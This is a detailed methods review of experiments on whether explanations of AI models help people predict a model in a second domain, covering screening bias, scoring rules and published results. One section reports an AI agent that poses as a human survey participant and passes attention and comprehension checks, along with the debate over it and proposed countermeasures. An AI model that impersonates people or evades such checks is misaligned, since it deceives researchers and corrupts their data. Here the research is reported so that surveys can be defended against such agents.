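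Montgomery and colleagues also demonstrate the problem in a real experiment with 1,234 people recruited online. Participants read a short biography of Allison Eid, a Colorado supreme court judge. For one group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Among everyone who answered, this fact lowered support for keeping Eid in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. But among people who placed themselves within one point of Eid on a seven-point ideology scale, it seemed to raise support by 0.26.

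The effect changed direction because the extra fact also changed who felt close to Eid. People who read it thought Eid was more conservative, so the people who felt close to Eid in that group were more conservative than their counterparts in the other group. The researchers were therefore comparing two different kinds of people. A comprehension screen can cause the same problem if the explanation affects who passes.

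Many experimenters make this kind of mistake. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers selected participants or adjusted their results using something that the treatment could have affected. About a quarter of the 75 studies dropped cases on that basis.

Dropping people who fail a screening question can bias a study even when pass rates are equal across groups. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, point out that different kinds of people may fail under different treatments. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in each group pass. One group's screen depends on arithmetic, and 40 stronger and 10 weaker people pass. The other's depends on patience, and 25 of each pass. If stronger people score 80 and weaker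 people score 50, the groups average 74 and 65, a 9-point gap caused by the screening alone.

The published numbers are not enough to tell whether a harder screen left one group with more able people in Wang and colleagues' study. In the health version, the groups differed in how well they recalled the factors for the original disease, although everyone had received the same explanation of it. The transfer explanation may have helped people remember those factors, because it displays them again alongside the scales. A harder screen for one group could also have produced this difference.

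### Ways to avoid or limit the bias

The best remedy is to give everyone the same screen before assigning them to groups. This suits transfer studies because all participants learn the same explanation of the original domain. Researchers can teach that explanation, screen people on it, and then assign those who pass to different explanations of the target domain. Aronow and colleagues show that screening before the treatment gives an unbiased estimate of its effect on people who pass, but not on those who fail.

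However, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) warn in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that measuring something before the treatment can change how people respond to it. A screen about factors might lead participants to study the factors more closely than they otherwise would. Every group answers the same screen, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the effect may differ from the effect on a nurse who wasn't screened. The screen should at least avoid mentioning the second domain, since that could prompt participants to look for connections.

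After participants are assigned to a target explanation, they still have to learn to read it. The researchers can teach them until everyone passes, explaining each mistake and then offering a new case, so nobody has to be excluded for wrong answers. Some people may still give up, and the researchers should count them by group. If one explanation takes twice as long to teach as another, the researchers should report that as a finding.

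Researchers can also let people who fail the screening continue and include everyone in the analysis. In the invented example, both groups would then average 65 and the false gain would disappear. Bo and colleagues paid £9.00 for a session that took a median of 96 minutes, so keeping the 336 people who failed would have added about £3,000 in base pay. Giving those people a shorter test would cost less, but everyone else would need to answer the same short set of questions.

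*To be or not to be in the sample?*, a simulation study of manipulation checks in accounting research, notes that some authors recommend excluding participants who fail the checks because this gives the statistical analysis more power, while others warn that it endangers the randomisation. The gain in power can be large. If an explanation helps only the half of participants who can read it, including everyone halves the average effect, and the researchers need about four times as many people to detect it. Giving everyone the same screen before random assignment gets most of this benefit without biasing the comparison.

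In some experiments, researchers cannot include everyone. Coppock (2019) discusses a study in which researchers emailed election officials under different names. Officials answered 70.5 percent of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8 percent from senders with Latino names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, but they could not measure friendliness when an official did not reply. In transfer studies, researchers rarely have this reason to exclude people, because those who fail a screen are still at their computers and could take the test.

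If the researchers have already sent those people away, they can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values the effect could have. In the invented example, 50 people in the new group averaged 80, and the scores of the other 50 are unknown. If the test runs from 0 to 100, the whole group's average lies between 40 and 90. The old group's average lies between 52.5 and 77.5. The effect of the new explanation could therefore be anything from −37.5 to +37.5, a range too wide to be of much use.

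Researchers can get a narrower range by estimating the effect only for people who would pass both screens, a group for which Aronow and colleagues also derive bounds. Suppose anyone who passes the hard screen would also pass the easy one. Then this group includes all 50 people who passed in the new group and 50 of the 75 who passed in the old group, though we don't know which 50. The effect is zero if they are the highest scorers, who average 80, and 15 if they are the lowest, who average 65. The range of 0 to 15 includes the true effect, which the simple comparison missed.

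Whatever remedy they choose, researchers should publish each group's questions, the pass mark, the number of attempts, and how many people in each group passed, failed or quit. In a sound study of the nurse's two models, researchers would teach everyone the diabetes explainer, screen them on it, and assign those who pass to different heart disease explanations. They would then help people until each could read the assigned explanation, and include everyone assigned in the analysis.

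### AI agents that pass the checks

All of this assumes the participants are people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys while posing as a person with a given age, education and income. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also read short scenarios and correctly answered comprehension questions and manipulation checks about them.

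The screening questions in transfer studies offer little protection against such an agent, because they mostly involve reading a table and doing simple arithmetic. Making them harder may increase the share of agents in the sample. Suppose 10 of the 500 people who start a study are actually agents, or 2 percent. If all the agents pass but only 32 percent of the humans do, agents will make up about 6 percent of those who remain.

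A few agents in each group could also make explanations look more helpful than they are. Wang and colleagues asked participants not to take notes, because the study measured what they could remember. An agent that keeps a record of every page would recall the target factors perfectly if its group had seen them, but would have nothing to recall if its group had received no explanation. A person who takes screenshots would have the same effect.

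Westwood showed that agents can pass these checks, but he didn't show that many of them are taking surveys, and he says nobody has a precise measure of how common they are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two later papers overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's article, rejected their reply in May 2026. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, so they have an interest in the answer.

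Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found no such infiltration yet. Two Prolific employees co-wrote the study. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who was not involved, called the analysis rigorous but saw a broader problem that includes organised fraud by humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an industry of people who take surveys for money and trade tips on how to get into them. One researcher it quotes says that apparent bots are often people abroad who speak little English.

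Honest participants may use AI too. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3 percent of a Prolific sample said they had used it to answer open-ended questions. In a transfer study, someone who pastes the table into a chatbot would pass the screening without learning to read the explanation.

Better trick questions are unlikely to solve this for long, since Westwood's agent passed the kinds of question survey companies already use to catch bots. Westwood calls for new standards for checking data and less reliance on online samples that anyone can easily join. *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), from the survey company Verasight, presents countermeasures based on his suggestions, although the company has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers.

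For a study of nurses, the most reliable safeguard is probably to recruit them through their hospitals and run the sessions in person or over live video. If that costs too much, researchers could run a small supervised group alongside the online one and compare the two. Much better recall in the online group would suggest that some of its participants had help.

Researchers should check identities before they assign anyone to a group. If they instead removed participants at the end because their answers looked too good, they would remove more people from the group with the better explanation, since a helpful explanation also produces very good answers. That would bring back the bias that comes from screening after assignment.

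## Running the trials and scoring what carried over

People who pass the screening can read the explanation. The trials then test what they can do in the target domain. The result depends heavily on how much they learn about that domain during the trials and on how the researchers score each estimate.

### One trial, page by page

Each trial in the experiments by Wang and colleagues fills three pages of the survey. The test page gives the readings for one case but hides the factors. Participants estimate the explainer's output with one slider and the neural network's output with another. They can also type remembered factors into the table to see what total those factors would produce. On the explanation page, participants see the same case with their group's explanation and estimate the network's output again. On the review page, they compare their answers with the actual outputs.

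In the first 6 of the 20 trials, participants also answer reflection questions. They name the two inputs that matter most in the case, say whether raising each one would raise or lower the estimate, and guess how far the explainer will be from the network. The other 14 trials omit these questions to keep the survey short. Wang and colleagues took this design from Bo and colleagues, whose participants did 5 trials with reflection questions and 25 without.

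Only the test page measures memory, because on the next page the explanation is on screen and people can copy from it. Bo and colleagues therefore report two separate scores: "sustained understanding", based on estimates made before the explanation appears, and "supported understanding", based on estimates made with it in view. Their statistical model also allows the benefit of seeing the explanation to differ between types of explanation. The model Wang and colleagues list has no such term, so its overall differences between groups average remembered and assisted answers together. An explanation could do well on that average because it is easy to copy from, even if people remember little of it.

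The printed example of the test page, taken from the transfer group, shows the PM2.5 factors already in their boxes, with only the scales left to fill in. According to the written procedure, the factors are hidden, so someone may have typed them in for the picture. But if the survey supplied them, the transfer group had much less to remember than the other groups.

### What each comparison can show

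Every group sees the original explanation for original cases. The groups differ in what they see on the explanation page for target cases. The table uses the tutorial case, with PM2.5 as the original domain and PM10 as the target.

| Group | What appears for the PM10 case | Explainer's output on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The readings only | None |
| Original explanation | The PM2.5 factors | 364 |
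| Separate target explanation | The PM10 factors | 395 |
| Transfer explanation | The PM2.5 factors, a scale for each, and the resulting PM10 factors | 395 |

Comparing the separate target explanation with no explanation shows whether explaining PM10 helps. This is close to what Davis and colleagues call the gold standard, in which everyone does the same task but a randomly chosen group gets no explanation. But the comparison provides little evidence about transfer, since a participant who had forgotten everything about PM2.5 could still benefit from seeing the PM10 factors.

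Comparing the original explanation with no explanation shows whether seeing the old factors helps or misleads people. For the two particle sizes, 364 is a decent starting point for reaching 395. For the two diseases, the old factor for blood sugar has the wrong sign. The original-explanation group learned in the tutorial that the explainer uses different factors for the two predictions, a warning that a nurse might not get.

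The most important comparison for Wang and colleagues' proposal is between the transfer explanation and the separate target explanation. Both groups see correct PM10 factors, so a difference in their scores should come from showing how those factors relate to the PM2.5 ones. But the transfer group also sees the PM2.5 factors again in every PM10 trial, which gives it extra practice remembering them. Adding a group that saw the two lists side by side, without scales, would separate the effect of the scales from that of the practice.

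Wang and colleagues dropped the original explanation from their second experiment, which changed the inputs. When temperature replaces air pressure, a target case comes with a temperature reading but no pressure reading. Participants could not apply the original factors without the pressure, and supplying it would give them a second estimate of the quantity they were trying to predict. Wang and colleagues call this data leakage and say it would be unrealistic. Because the original explanation was dropped, the second experiment cannot show whether seeing the original factors helps or misleads people.

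### Mixing the domains or teaching them in turn

Wang and colleagues draw each trial at random from the two domains. If both are equally likely, only one participant in eight sees at least three PM2.5 cases before the first PM10 case, so most people are still learning the original explainer when PM10 appears. The amount of practice also varies by chance, and about 1 participant in 50 would get five or fewer PM10 cases out of 20. Giving everyone ten of each, in random order, would remove this variation.

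The review page makes it harder to interpret the results as transfer. After each PM10 case, participants see the right answer, so they can learn about PM10 directly instead of working it out from PM2.5.

It is unclear what the no-explanation group saw at this point. According to the procedure, participants compared their answers with the outputs of both the explainer and the network, so this group would have seen the explainer's output for every PM10 case. Wang and colleagues' survey screenshots show review pages only for the transfer group, and the PM10 review page includes the full table of factors and scales. If the no-explanation group saw a similar table, it received the explanation on the page after it answered.

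People can learn a lot from the outputs alone. The PM10 explainer's output is higher than the PM2.5 explainer's by 31 in the tutorial case, about 33 in the sample trial, and 29 for the average case. After a few reviews, a participant might notice the pattern and predict PM10 accurately by adding 30 to a PM2.5 estimate, without knowing which factors had changed. This shortcut would not work for the two diseases, because the gap between their outputs depends on the patient's blood sugar.

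Mixed trials with feedback are still a fair test of whether people can learn about two models at once and keep them apart. This is useful to know because a nurse who uses both models every day sees both outputs for many patients and has to do the same. But this design can't show what someone who knows only the diabetes model would expect from the heart disease model.

To find that out, researchers need to teach people the original domain, take the explanation away, and then test them on target cases without telling them the answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a staged design like this within single domains. Their participants, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, studied 16 cases along with the model's predictions. They then predicted the model's output for new cases without looking back at the first 16. Afterward, they studied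 the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the model's output for the new cases again.

The test never included the cases shown with explanations, so no explanation could reveal an answer. *ConSim* (2025), a testing framework in which a language model can take the participant's place, has the same rule. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. However, participants had also studied the 16 cases twice by then, and the repetition alone may have helped. Adding a group that studied the cases twice without explanations would show how much of the improvement came from repetition.

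Taking the aid away can change the conclusion. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, some of them with help from an AI. Those with help did better while they had it, but on the final problems, without it, they solved 71 percent, compared with 77 percent in the control group. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a clear gain with AI help in a game scored in discs. After the help was removed, the difference was 0.25 discs per game, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.58 to 1.09, which is consistent with no difference. In both experiments the AI helped with the task itself instead of explaining a model, but the results show why a score achieved with help can't be used to measure performance without it.

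*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds that researchers should specify what the comparison group does instead, such as practising the task without AI, and let some time pass before testing.

Staged designs have drawbacks too. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned when they had to make predictions. The target domain also comes last, when people are more practised but more tired. Including a group that first does the same amount of work on an unrelated model would help separate the effects of practice and fatigue from transfer. Davis and colleagues describe a more flexible version, in which people move back and forth between studying and testing while researchers record how long they take and how many rounds they complete. In a transfer study, this would show whether people learn the heart disease explainer faster if they already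 know the diabetes explainer.

### Scoring the predictions

Wang and colleagues score each prediction by how far it is from the explainer's output:

log prediction error = ln |answer − explainer's output for the case's own domain|

Researchers take the logarithm of each error because a few people make enormous errors, which would dominate an ordinary average. Suppose a participant's errors on three cases are 5, 5 and 320. The ordinary average is 110. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 20, which better describes a typical error. But if the case with an error of 320 is a patient, it may be the one that matters most, so researchers should also report how often people make very large errors.

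The size of an error doesn't show where it came from. To find out whether participants were using the wrong explainer, Wang and colleagues compare each answer with the outputs of both:

log ratio = ln |answer − output for the wrong domain| − ln |answer − output for the right domain|

They call this measure Weight of Advice, a term from research on how people use advice. It is positive when the answer is closer to the right domain's output and negative when the answer is closer to the wrong domain's. In the PM10 case, the right output is 395 and the wrong one is 364. An answer of 370 is 6 away from the wrong output and 25 away from the right one, so its log ratio is ln 6 − ln 25 = −1.43. An answer of 390 gives ln 26 − ln 5 = 1.65.

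| Answer | Error | Log prediction error | Log ratio | Within 10 percent of 395? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 25 | 3.22 | −1.43 | Yes |
| 380 | 15 | 2.71 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 390 | 5 | 1.61 | 1.65 | Yes |
| 394 | 1 | 0 | 3.40 | Yes |
| 700 | 305 | 5.72 | 0.10 | No |

The first four answers would all count as correct on the feedback screen, but the log ratio separates the person who is probably still using PM2.5 from the one who has adjusted. A log ratio near zero is ambiguous because the answer could be about halfway between the two outputs, like 380, or far from both, like 700. The prediction error distinguishes these cases.

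The log ratio also becomes unstable when an answer is very close to one of the outputs. An answer of 394 scores 3.40 and an answer of 394.9 scores 5.73, although so small a difference doesn't show that the second person understands PM10 much better. An answer of exactly 395 has no score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The log prediction error has the same problem. Researchers can solve it by counting any distance below 1 as 1, as long as they choose that limit before seeing the data.

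The log ratio is also unreliable when the domain gap, the difference between the two explainers' outputs for the same case, is small. If the two explainers gave 300 and 303, an answer of 301 would score −0.69 and 302 would score +0.69. On a slider from 0 to 1,000, a difference of 1 probably comes from an unsteady hand. Wang and colleagues allow for this by splitting cases at the median domain gap and including the split in their statistical model. (Their footnote labels the larger gaps "close" and the smaller ones "far", apparently by mistake.) It would be safer to choose test cases whose outputs differ clearly.

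A simpler score would be the answer's position between the two outputs, (answer − 364) ÷ (395 − 364). It is 0 for someone who reuses the PM2.5 output unchanged and 1 for a perfect answer. An answer of 370 scores 0.19, 390 scores 0.84, and 700 scores 10.8, which is obviously far off. This score still needs a reasonable domain gap, but exact answers cause no difficulty.

### Scoring memory for factors and relations

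After the trials, participants type in the factors they remember for both domains. Wang and colleagues score each one by its percentage error, again with a logarithm:

log recall error = ln (|recalled factor − true factor| ÷ |true factor| × 100)

Someone who remembers a factor of 0.30 as 0.33 is 10 percent out and scores ln 10, or 2.30. Dividing by the true factor makes errors on large and small factors comparable, but it oddly penalizes forgetting a factor's sign more than forgetting the factor entirely. For example, wind speed has a factor of −1.9. A participant who remembers 1.9 but forgets the minus sign is 200 percent out, while one who has no idea and enters 0 is 100 percent out.

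Rounding can also make a correctly remembered number count as wrong. The screen displays the carbon monoxide factor as 0.04, but the exact value is about 0.036. If the researchers score against the exact value, an answer of 0.04 is over 11 percent too high, and the survey accepts only answers within 10 percent. Participants could see the exact value by hovering over the number, but remembering the displayed value shouldn't count as a mistake.

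Participants also say how the factors relate across domains. The right answers come from dividing one factor by the other:

size of the relation = |target factor ÷ original factor|

direction of the relation = the sign of target factor ÷ original factor

For size, participants choose from five levels: more than 1.5 times smaller, up to 1.5 times smaller, similar, up to 1.5 times bigger, and more than 1.5 times bigger. Their error is the number of levels between their choice and the right one. Going from diabetes to heart disease, the factor for age becomes 1.6 times bigger, so "up to 1.5 times bigger" is wrong by one level and "similar" is wrong by two. For direction, participants choose "same" or "opposite".

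When the two domains are alike, participants can score well on these questions by guessing. Every factor has the same sign for PM2.5 and PM10, so a participant who ticks "same" every time gets full marks for direction. Ticking "similar" for all six sizes gives an average error of 0.5 levels, compared with 1.3 for random answers. The direction question is much more informative for the two diseases, because the blood sugar factor changes sign between them.

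### Prior knowledge

People may do well in a target domain because they already know the subject. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, show how large this effect can be. They asked 96 English speakers from the US, the UK and Ireland to judge whether a neural network had correctly identified handwritten digits. Some were Arabic numerals and others were in Kannada, an Indian script that English speakers rarely know. With each digit, participants saw three similar examples from the network's training data as an explanation.

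Participants recognised the network's mistakes 77 percent of the time with familiar Arabic numerals but only 43 percent with Kannada digits. If a researcher had used Kannada as the original domain and Arabic numerals as the target, the rise from 43 to 77 percent could have been mistaken for impressive transfer. Ford and Keane had some people start with each script to separate the effect of familiarity from that of practice, and the order made no difference. Everyone in the study saw explanations, so it measures the effect of familiarity, not of explaining.

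Wang and colleagues also randomise which domain is the original. This stops one domain's difficulty from affecting only the target scores, but people's existing knowledge, such as that high blood sugar is bad for the heart, can still influence their answers. Researchers can measure this influence by asking for a few predictions before teaching anything. They can also choose cases in which real-world knowledge doesn't help. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of cases in which their model was right and wrong, so participants could not succeed by guessing the truth. A study of numerical predictions could include cases where the model's predictions are far too high or too low.

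### Bonuses, repeated answers and many comparisons

Wang and colleagues paid participants a bonus for accurate answers in their experiments, but participants could sometimes earn it without noticing that the domain had changed. A participant who answered 364 for the PM10 case was close enough to earn the same three pence as one who answered 395. Participants could earn up to £1.10 more for remembering factors and relations, which rewarded attention to the differences between domains. If researchers want people to distinguish the domains during the trials, they should set the margin for earning the accuracy bonus smaller than the domain gap.

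Each participant gives many answers, and a person who does well on one case tends to do well on others. Researchers who treat the answers as independent will be far too confident. If Wang and colleagues assigned people evenly, each explanation had about 50 participants in each application, who together completed 1,000 trials. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information about the group:

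equivalent independent answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation between a person's answers)

If each person gives 20 answers and the correlation between one person's answers is, for example, 0.3, then 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 149 independent ones. Wang and colleagues account for this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates how well each person tends to do and how hard each case tends to be, as well as the effect of the explanation. Hase and Bansal repeatedly drew new samples of both people and cases from their data to see how much the results varied. They had over 2,000 answers but only 39 completed tests across ten conditions. Their largest improvement was 11 percentage points, plus or minus about 9.

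Wang and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for the time each participant took, which the explanation itself may affect. Adjusting for something the treatment can change may bias the comparison, as screening after assignment can. The model also leaves out the trial number, which Bo and colleagues included. Without it, readers can't tell whether the transfer group did better on its first target cases or only improved faster with feedback.

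Studies with many measures will also produce some differences by chance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Wang and colleagues made 70 comparisons in each experiment, so even if the explanations had no effect, about 3.5 p-values would fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05 on average.

They limit this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/70, the next with 0.05 × 2/70, and so on. The largest p-value within its own limit becomes the cut-off for all. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the significant results to about 5 percent. The cut-off was 0.0205 in the experiment that changed the prediction and 0.0114 in the one that changed the inputs. A difference in how easy people found the target explanation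 for air pollution had a p-value of 0.0251, so it doesn't count as significant.

### A checklist for judging a published study

- Did any group take the target test without first learning the original domain? If not, the study can compare explanations but can't show how much the original learning contributed.
- Did participants answer before seeing any explanation or correct answer for the target domain? Look for those results separately.
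- What exactly did the no-explanation group see, including in the tutorial and at review?
- Do the groups differ only in the feature that the researchers credit, or also in practice, reading time or screening questions?
- What would someone score by applying the original explainer unchanged, or by giving the same answer to every question about relations?
- Are the two explainers' outputs far enough apart on the test cases to show which one a person is using?
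- Did the researchers measure prior knowledge, and did they test transfer in both directions?
- How many people, not answers, were in each group, and how many comparisons did the researchers make?

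## When explanations have helped people with a second domain

A second domain can involve a new kind of case, a new quantity to predict or new inputs. Researchers have tested explanations for all three, and explaining the second domain usually helped people predict what the model would do there. It is less clear how much people gain when the explanation also states how the second domain differs from the first.

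### New kinds of case

In the house-price experiment by Bo and colleagues, the two domains are houses with less than 2,500 square feet of living area and houses with more. The price rises faster with size among the larger houses. In one explanation, an extra thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the estimate for a smaller house and $215,000 for a larger one.

Each of the 160 participants learned from one of four kinds of explanation: a single list of factors, separate lists for the two house sizes, a general list with changes for larger houses, or a different list for each house. They then worked through 30 houses, drawn from a pool with equal numbers of each size. Before seeing the explanation for a house, people with the single list guessed the model's prediction with an average error of $270,100, compared with $172,600 for the other three groups. Bo and colleagues report this as 16.5 percent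 lower error, but they divided the difference by the average house price. As a share of the single-list group's error, the reduction is about 36 percent.

Some of this difference comes from the explainers themselves, because one list of factors cannot fit both kinds of house well. The table shows the average distance between each explainer's output and the model's prediction. A participant who applied the explanation perfectly would be off by roughly that much.

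| Explanation | Smaller houses | Larger houses | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single list | $54,300 | $107,000 | $80,700 |
| Separate lists | $35,100 | $85,100 | $60,100 |
| General list with changes | $41,300 | $87,700 | $64,500 |
| Different list for each house | $26,900 | $47,000 | $37,000 |

On an equal mix of houses, the single list is about $27,000 further from the model than the other three on average. Participants' errors differed by about $97,000, so the explainers' own errors probably account for only part of the gap. This comparison is rough because the table's figures come from the full set of houses, not the 100 used in the test.

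Stating the second domain as a set of changes to a general list made people faster, but they were only about as accurate as people with separate lists. People with the single list or the list with changes took 46.8 seconds per house on average, compared with 55.7 seconds for people with separate lists or a different list for each house. Bo and colleagues had also expected the changes to be easier to remember, but the difference in recall between the list with changes and the separate lists was small and not significant.

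The explanation that gave a different list for each house was the most faithful, and people did well while they could see it. It helped less after it was removed, especially with larger houses, because people had no stable factors to learn. The size of this disadvantage is uncertain because Bo and colleagues give $104,600 both as the reduction in average error for the two groups who learned factors by house size and as those groups' average error. The first reading fits the percentage they report, and it would put those groups' average error at about $188,000, against $292,800 for the comparison group.

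Participants didn't seem to notice any of these differences. They rated all four explanations as somewhat helpful, averaging 0.84 on a scale from −3 to 3, with no significant difference between groups. In a smaller study with 14 students, one participant thought the list with changes would give more accurate values than separate lists, although it is slightly less faithful.

Participants practised on both smaller and larger houses and saw the model's prediction after each house, so everyone had seen larger houses before the later trials. The experiment therefore shows which explanation helps people learn two domains together, but not whether knowing about smaller houses helps with larger ones.

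Bo and colleagues also note that they tested only one subject area with four inputs in a single session. They think people might learn separate lists better with more time, and they don't expect the list with changes to help experts much. They did not test whether any of the explanations helped people make better decisions, such as whether to buy a house.

### A new quantity to predict

Wang and colleagues' first experiment used the two diseases and two particle sizes. They gave each of the 400 participants the original, separate or transfer explanation, or no explanation of the target domain.

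Wang and colleagues tested whether explanation type had an overall effect or an interaction with domain. An overall effect is a difference between groups across original and target cases combined. An interaction means that the differences between groups depended on whether the cases were original or target. Everyone received the same explanation of the original domain, so an explanation that specifically helps with the target should produce an interaction.

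The table gives the p-values for this experiment and for the second one, which changed the inputs. The corrected cut-offs are 0.0205 for the first experiment and 0.0114 for the second.

| Effect of explanation type on | New quantity: air pollution | New quantity: health | New inputs: air pollution | New inputs: health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, overall | 0.0016 | not significant | 0.0193 (misses) | 0.0379 (misses) |
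| Prediction error, interaction with domain | 0.0290 (misses) | 0.0005 | below 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Closeness to the right explainer, overall | 0.0108 | 0.0304 (misses) | not significant | not significant |
| Closeness to the right explainer, interaction with domain | not significant | below 0.0001 | not significant | not significant |
| Recall of target factors | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.0105 | below 0.0001 |
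| Size of relations between factors | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | not asked | not asked |
| Direction of relations between factors | 0.0081 | below 0.0001 | not asked | not asked |
| Relations between inputs | not asked | not asked | 0.0106 | 0.0148 (misses) |

For air pollution, explanation type had an overall effect on prediction error, but the interaction was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues also compared the groups and ranked the transfer group ahead of the other three on both target and original cases. There is no obvious reason why an explanation of PM10 would improve predictions of PM2.5. The most likely cause is the transfer group's extra practice with the PM2.5 factors, which may also explain some of its advantage on PM10.

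The two explainers were so similar that the group that saw only the PM2.5 factors also did about as well on PM10 cases as the group that saw the correct PM10 factors.

The health results have the opposite pattern. There was no overall effect on prediction error or on closeness to the right explainer, as measured by the log ratio, but there was a clear interaction for both. We would expect this if the explanation of the target matters most when the old factors mislead, as the blood sugar factor does. The effect on prediction error also varied with the domain gap, although that result only just reaches the threshold.

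According to Wang and colleagues, people who received explanations predicted target outputs more accurately, and those with the transfer explanation stayed closest to the right explainer. An interaction doesn't show which group did best, and they give the group averages only in graphs and rank the groups without reporting p-values, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was or how strongly the data support each difference in the rankings. The predictions also mix remembered answers with assisted ones.

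Recall of the target factors is a purer test of memory, and it differed clearly by explanation type in both applications. Wang and colleagues write that the transfer group remembered factors better than all the others, but in their own ranking for air pollution, the three groups with explanations tied, ahead of the group with none. Even people who had seen only the PM2.5 factors did as well as the transfer group, because repeating those factors gives nearly the right answers for PM10. The no-explanation group had also learned the PM2.5 factors and could have repeated them, but its tutorial stated that the explainer did not cover PM10, which may have discouraged people from trying.

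The best evidence that stating the changes helps comes from the questions about how much larger or smaller each factor became. For air pollution, only the transfer group did better than the others on these questions. All three explanations improved answers about whether the factors had the same sign. The transfer group had read the size changes in its explanation, so its better answers show that people can learn a stated relation and remember it until the end of the session. People who saw the two lists of factors separately could have worked out the size changes by division, but apparently few did.

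Participants' ratings depended on the subject. With air pollution, they rated any explanation of the target as more helpful than none, and found the relation between the domains clearest with the transfer explanation. With health, neither rating differed significantly between groups. Wang and colleagues suspect that the health version was too complex to master in one sitting. Some students in their think-aloud study preferred the plain lists because they were easier to understand, while another found the scales useful for comparing the risks of the two diseases.

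### New inputs

In the second experiment by Wang and colleagues, the predicted quantity stays the same but some of the inputs change. The air pollution version swaps air pressure for temperature, or the reverse, and the health version swaps BMI and high blood pressure for weight and height, or the reverse. The 222 participants saw either no explanation of the target domain, a separate explanation of it, or a transfer explanation with a grid of numbers for converting between the two sets of inputs. For example, multiplying pressure's factor of −1.8 by −0.7 gives temperature's factor of about 1.3.

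Wang and colleagues conclude that the transfer explanation "best improves understanding and appropriate domain alignment", while noting that people did worse with health than with air pollution. Only part of this conclusion holds at their corrected significance thresholds. In both applications, the overall effect of explanation type on prediction error is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 but not at the corrected threshold of 0.0114. The interaction between explanation type and domain is well within the corrected threshold, so explanation type did affect predictions, but differently for original and target cases.

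In the health version, people with the transfer explanation did about as well on target cases, where it should have helped most, as people with the separate explanation. Both groups did better than people with no explanation. The transfer group did better than the others only on original cases. Explaining the second set of inputs helped people predict from it, but relating it to the first set brought no further detectable gain.

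Wang and colleagues report that, in the air pollution version, people with the transfer explanation stayed closer to the right explainer, as measured by the log ratio. The results do not support this claim about alignment, because neither the overall effect nor the interaction with domain is significant. The closest to significant is an interaction with the size of the domain gap, but its p-value of 0.0302 misses the threshold.

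Explanation type had a significant effect on recall of the target factors in both applications, though only narrowly for air pollution. In the health application, the separate and transfer explanations again ranked equally. Wang and colleagues also mention slightly better recall of the original factors in the transfer group, but explanation type had no significant effect on this in either application.

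People given the transfer explanation were better at identifying which inputs rise and fall together. This result meets the threshold for air pollution but not for health, although Wang and colleagues report it for both. The grid shows how inputs are related, which is hard to work out from separate lists. Three students who had seen separate lists assumed that inputs with similar factors must be related, but two inputs can affect a prediction equally without being related.

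The health version may also have been ill-suited to the grid, since weight and height determine BMI but do not predict blood pressure well. One student knew how BMI depends on height and weight but saw no connection between blood pressure and the other inputs. Of the 11 students who tried the grid, six found the relations in it clear, and one wanted fewer numbers. In the main experiment, ratings of helpfulness, ease of use and clarity did not differ significantly between groups.

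Wang and colleagues conclude that people learn a change in the predicted quantity more easily than a change in the inputs. The results fit this conclusion, but they ran the two experiments separately, with different people and different screens, so they did not test the comparison directly. They also expect a change in the kind of case to be the easiest, because adding an adjustment is simpler than multiplying by a scale, but this remains a guess.

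### Learning the subject from a model

People can also use a model's explanations to learn its subject and later do the task without the model. Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Domain Knowledge with (X)AI-Based Learning Systems*, taught 249 novices to recognise cancer in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). They trained a neural network on images that medical experts had labelled. In each of ten rounds, participants studied one image with cancer and one without, then classified four others. About half saw highlights on the study images marking the areas that had most influenced the network. The rest saw the same kind of labelled images without highlights.

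Both groups improved. In the last round, people who had studied the highlights classified 84.65 percent of images correctly, compared with 82.37 percent for the others. The difference averaged about 2.5 percentage points over all ten rounds. Spitzer and colleagues call the effect of the highlights significant, but its p-value was 0.077, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Most of the learning seems to have come from the labelled examples, which everyone received.

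The highlights may have helped some people more than others. Among participants whose questionnaire answers suggested they were less comfortable with visual information, average accuracy was 79.9 percent with highlights and 76.0 percent without. Among the more visual participants, it was 81.4 percent with highlights and 80.2 percent without. The evidence for this difference is also weak, since it is significant only at the 0.1 level.

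The study tested only one domain, since every test image belonged to the same task. The "transferring" in its title refers to knowledge passing from experts to novices through the network. Participants applied what they had learned to new cases, which is necessary for transfer between domains but much easier. A test of transfer between domains could have asked them to look for cancer in another kind of scan and compared them with people who had not studied the mammograms.

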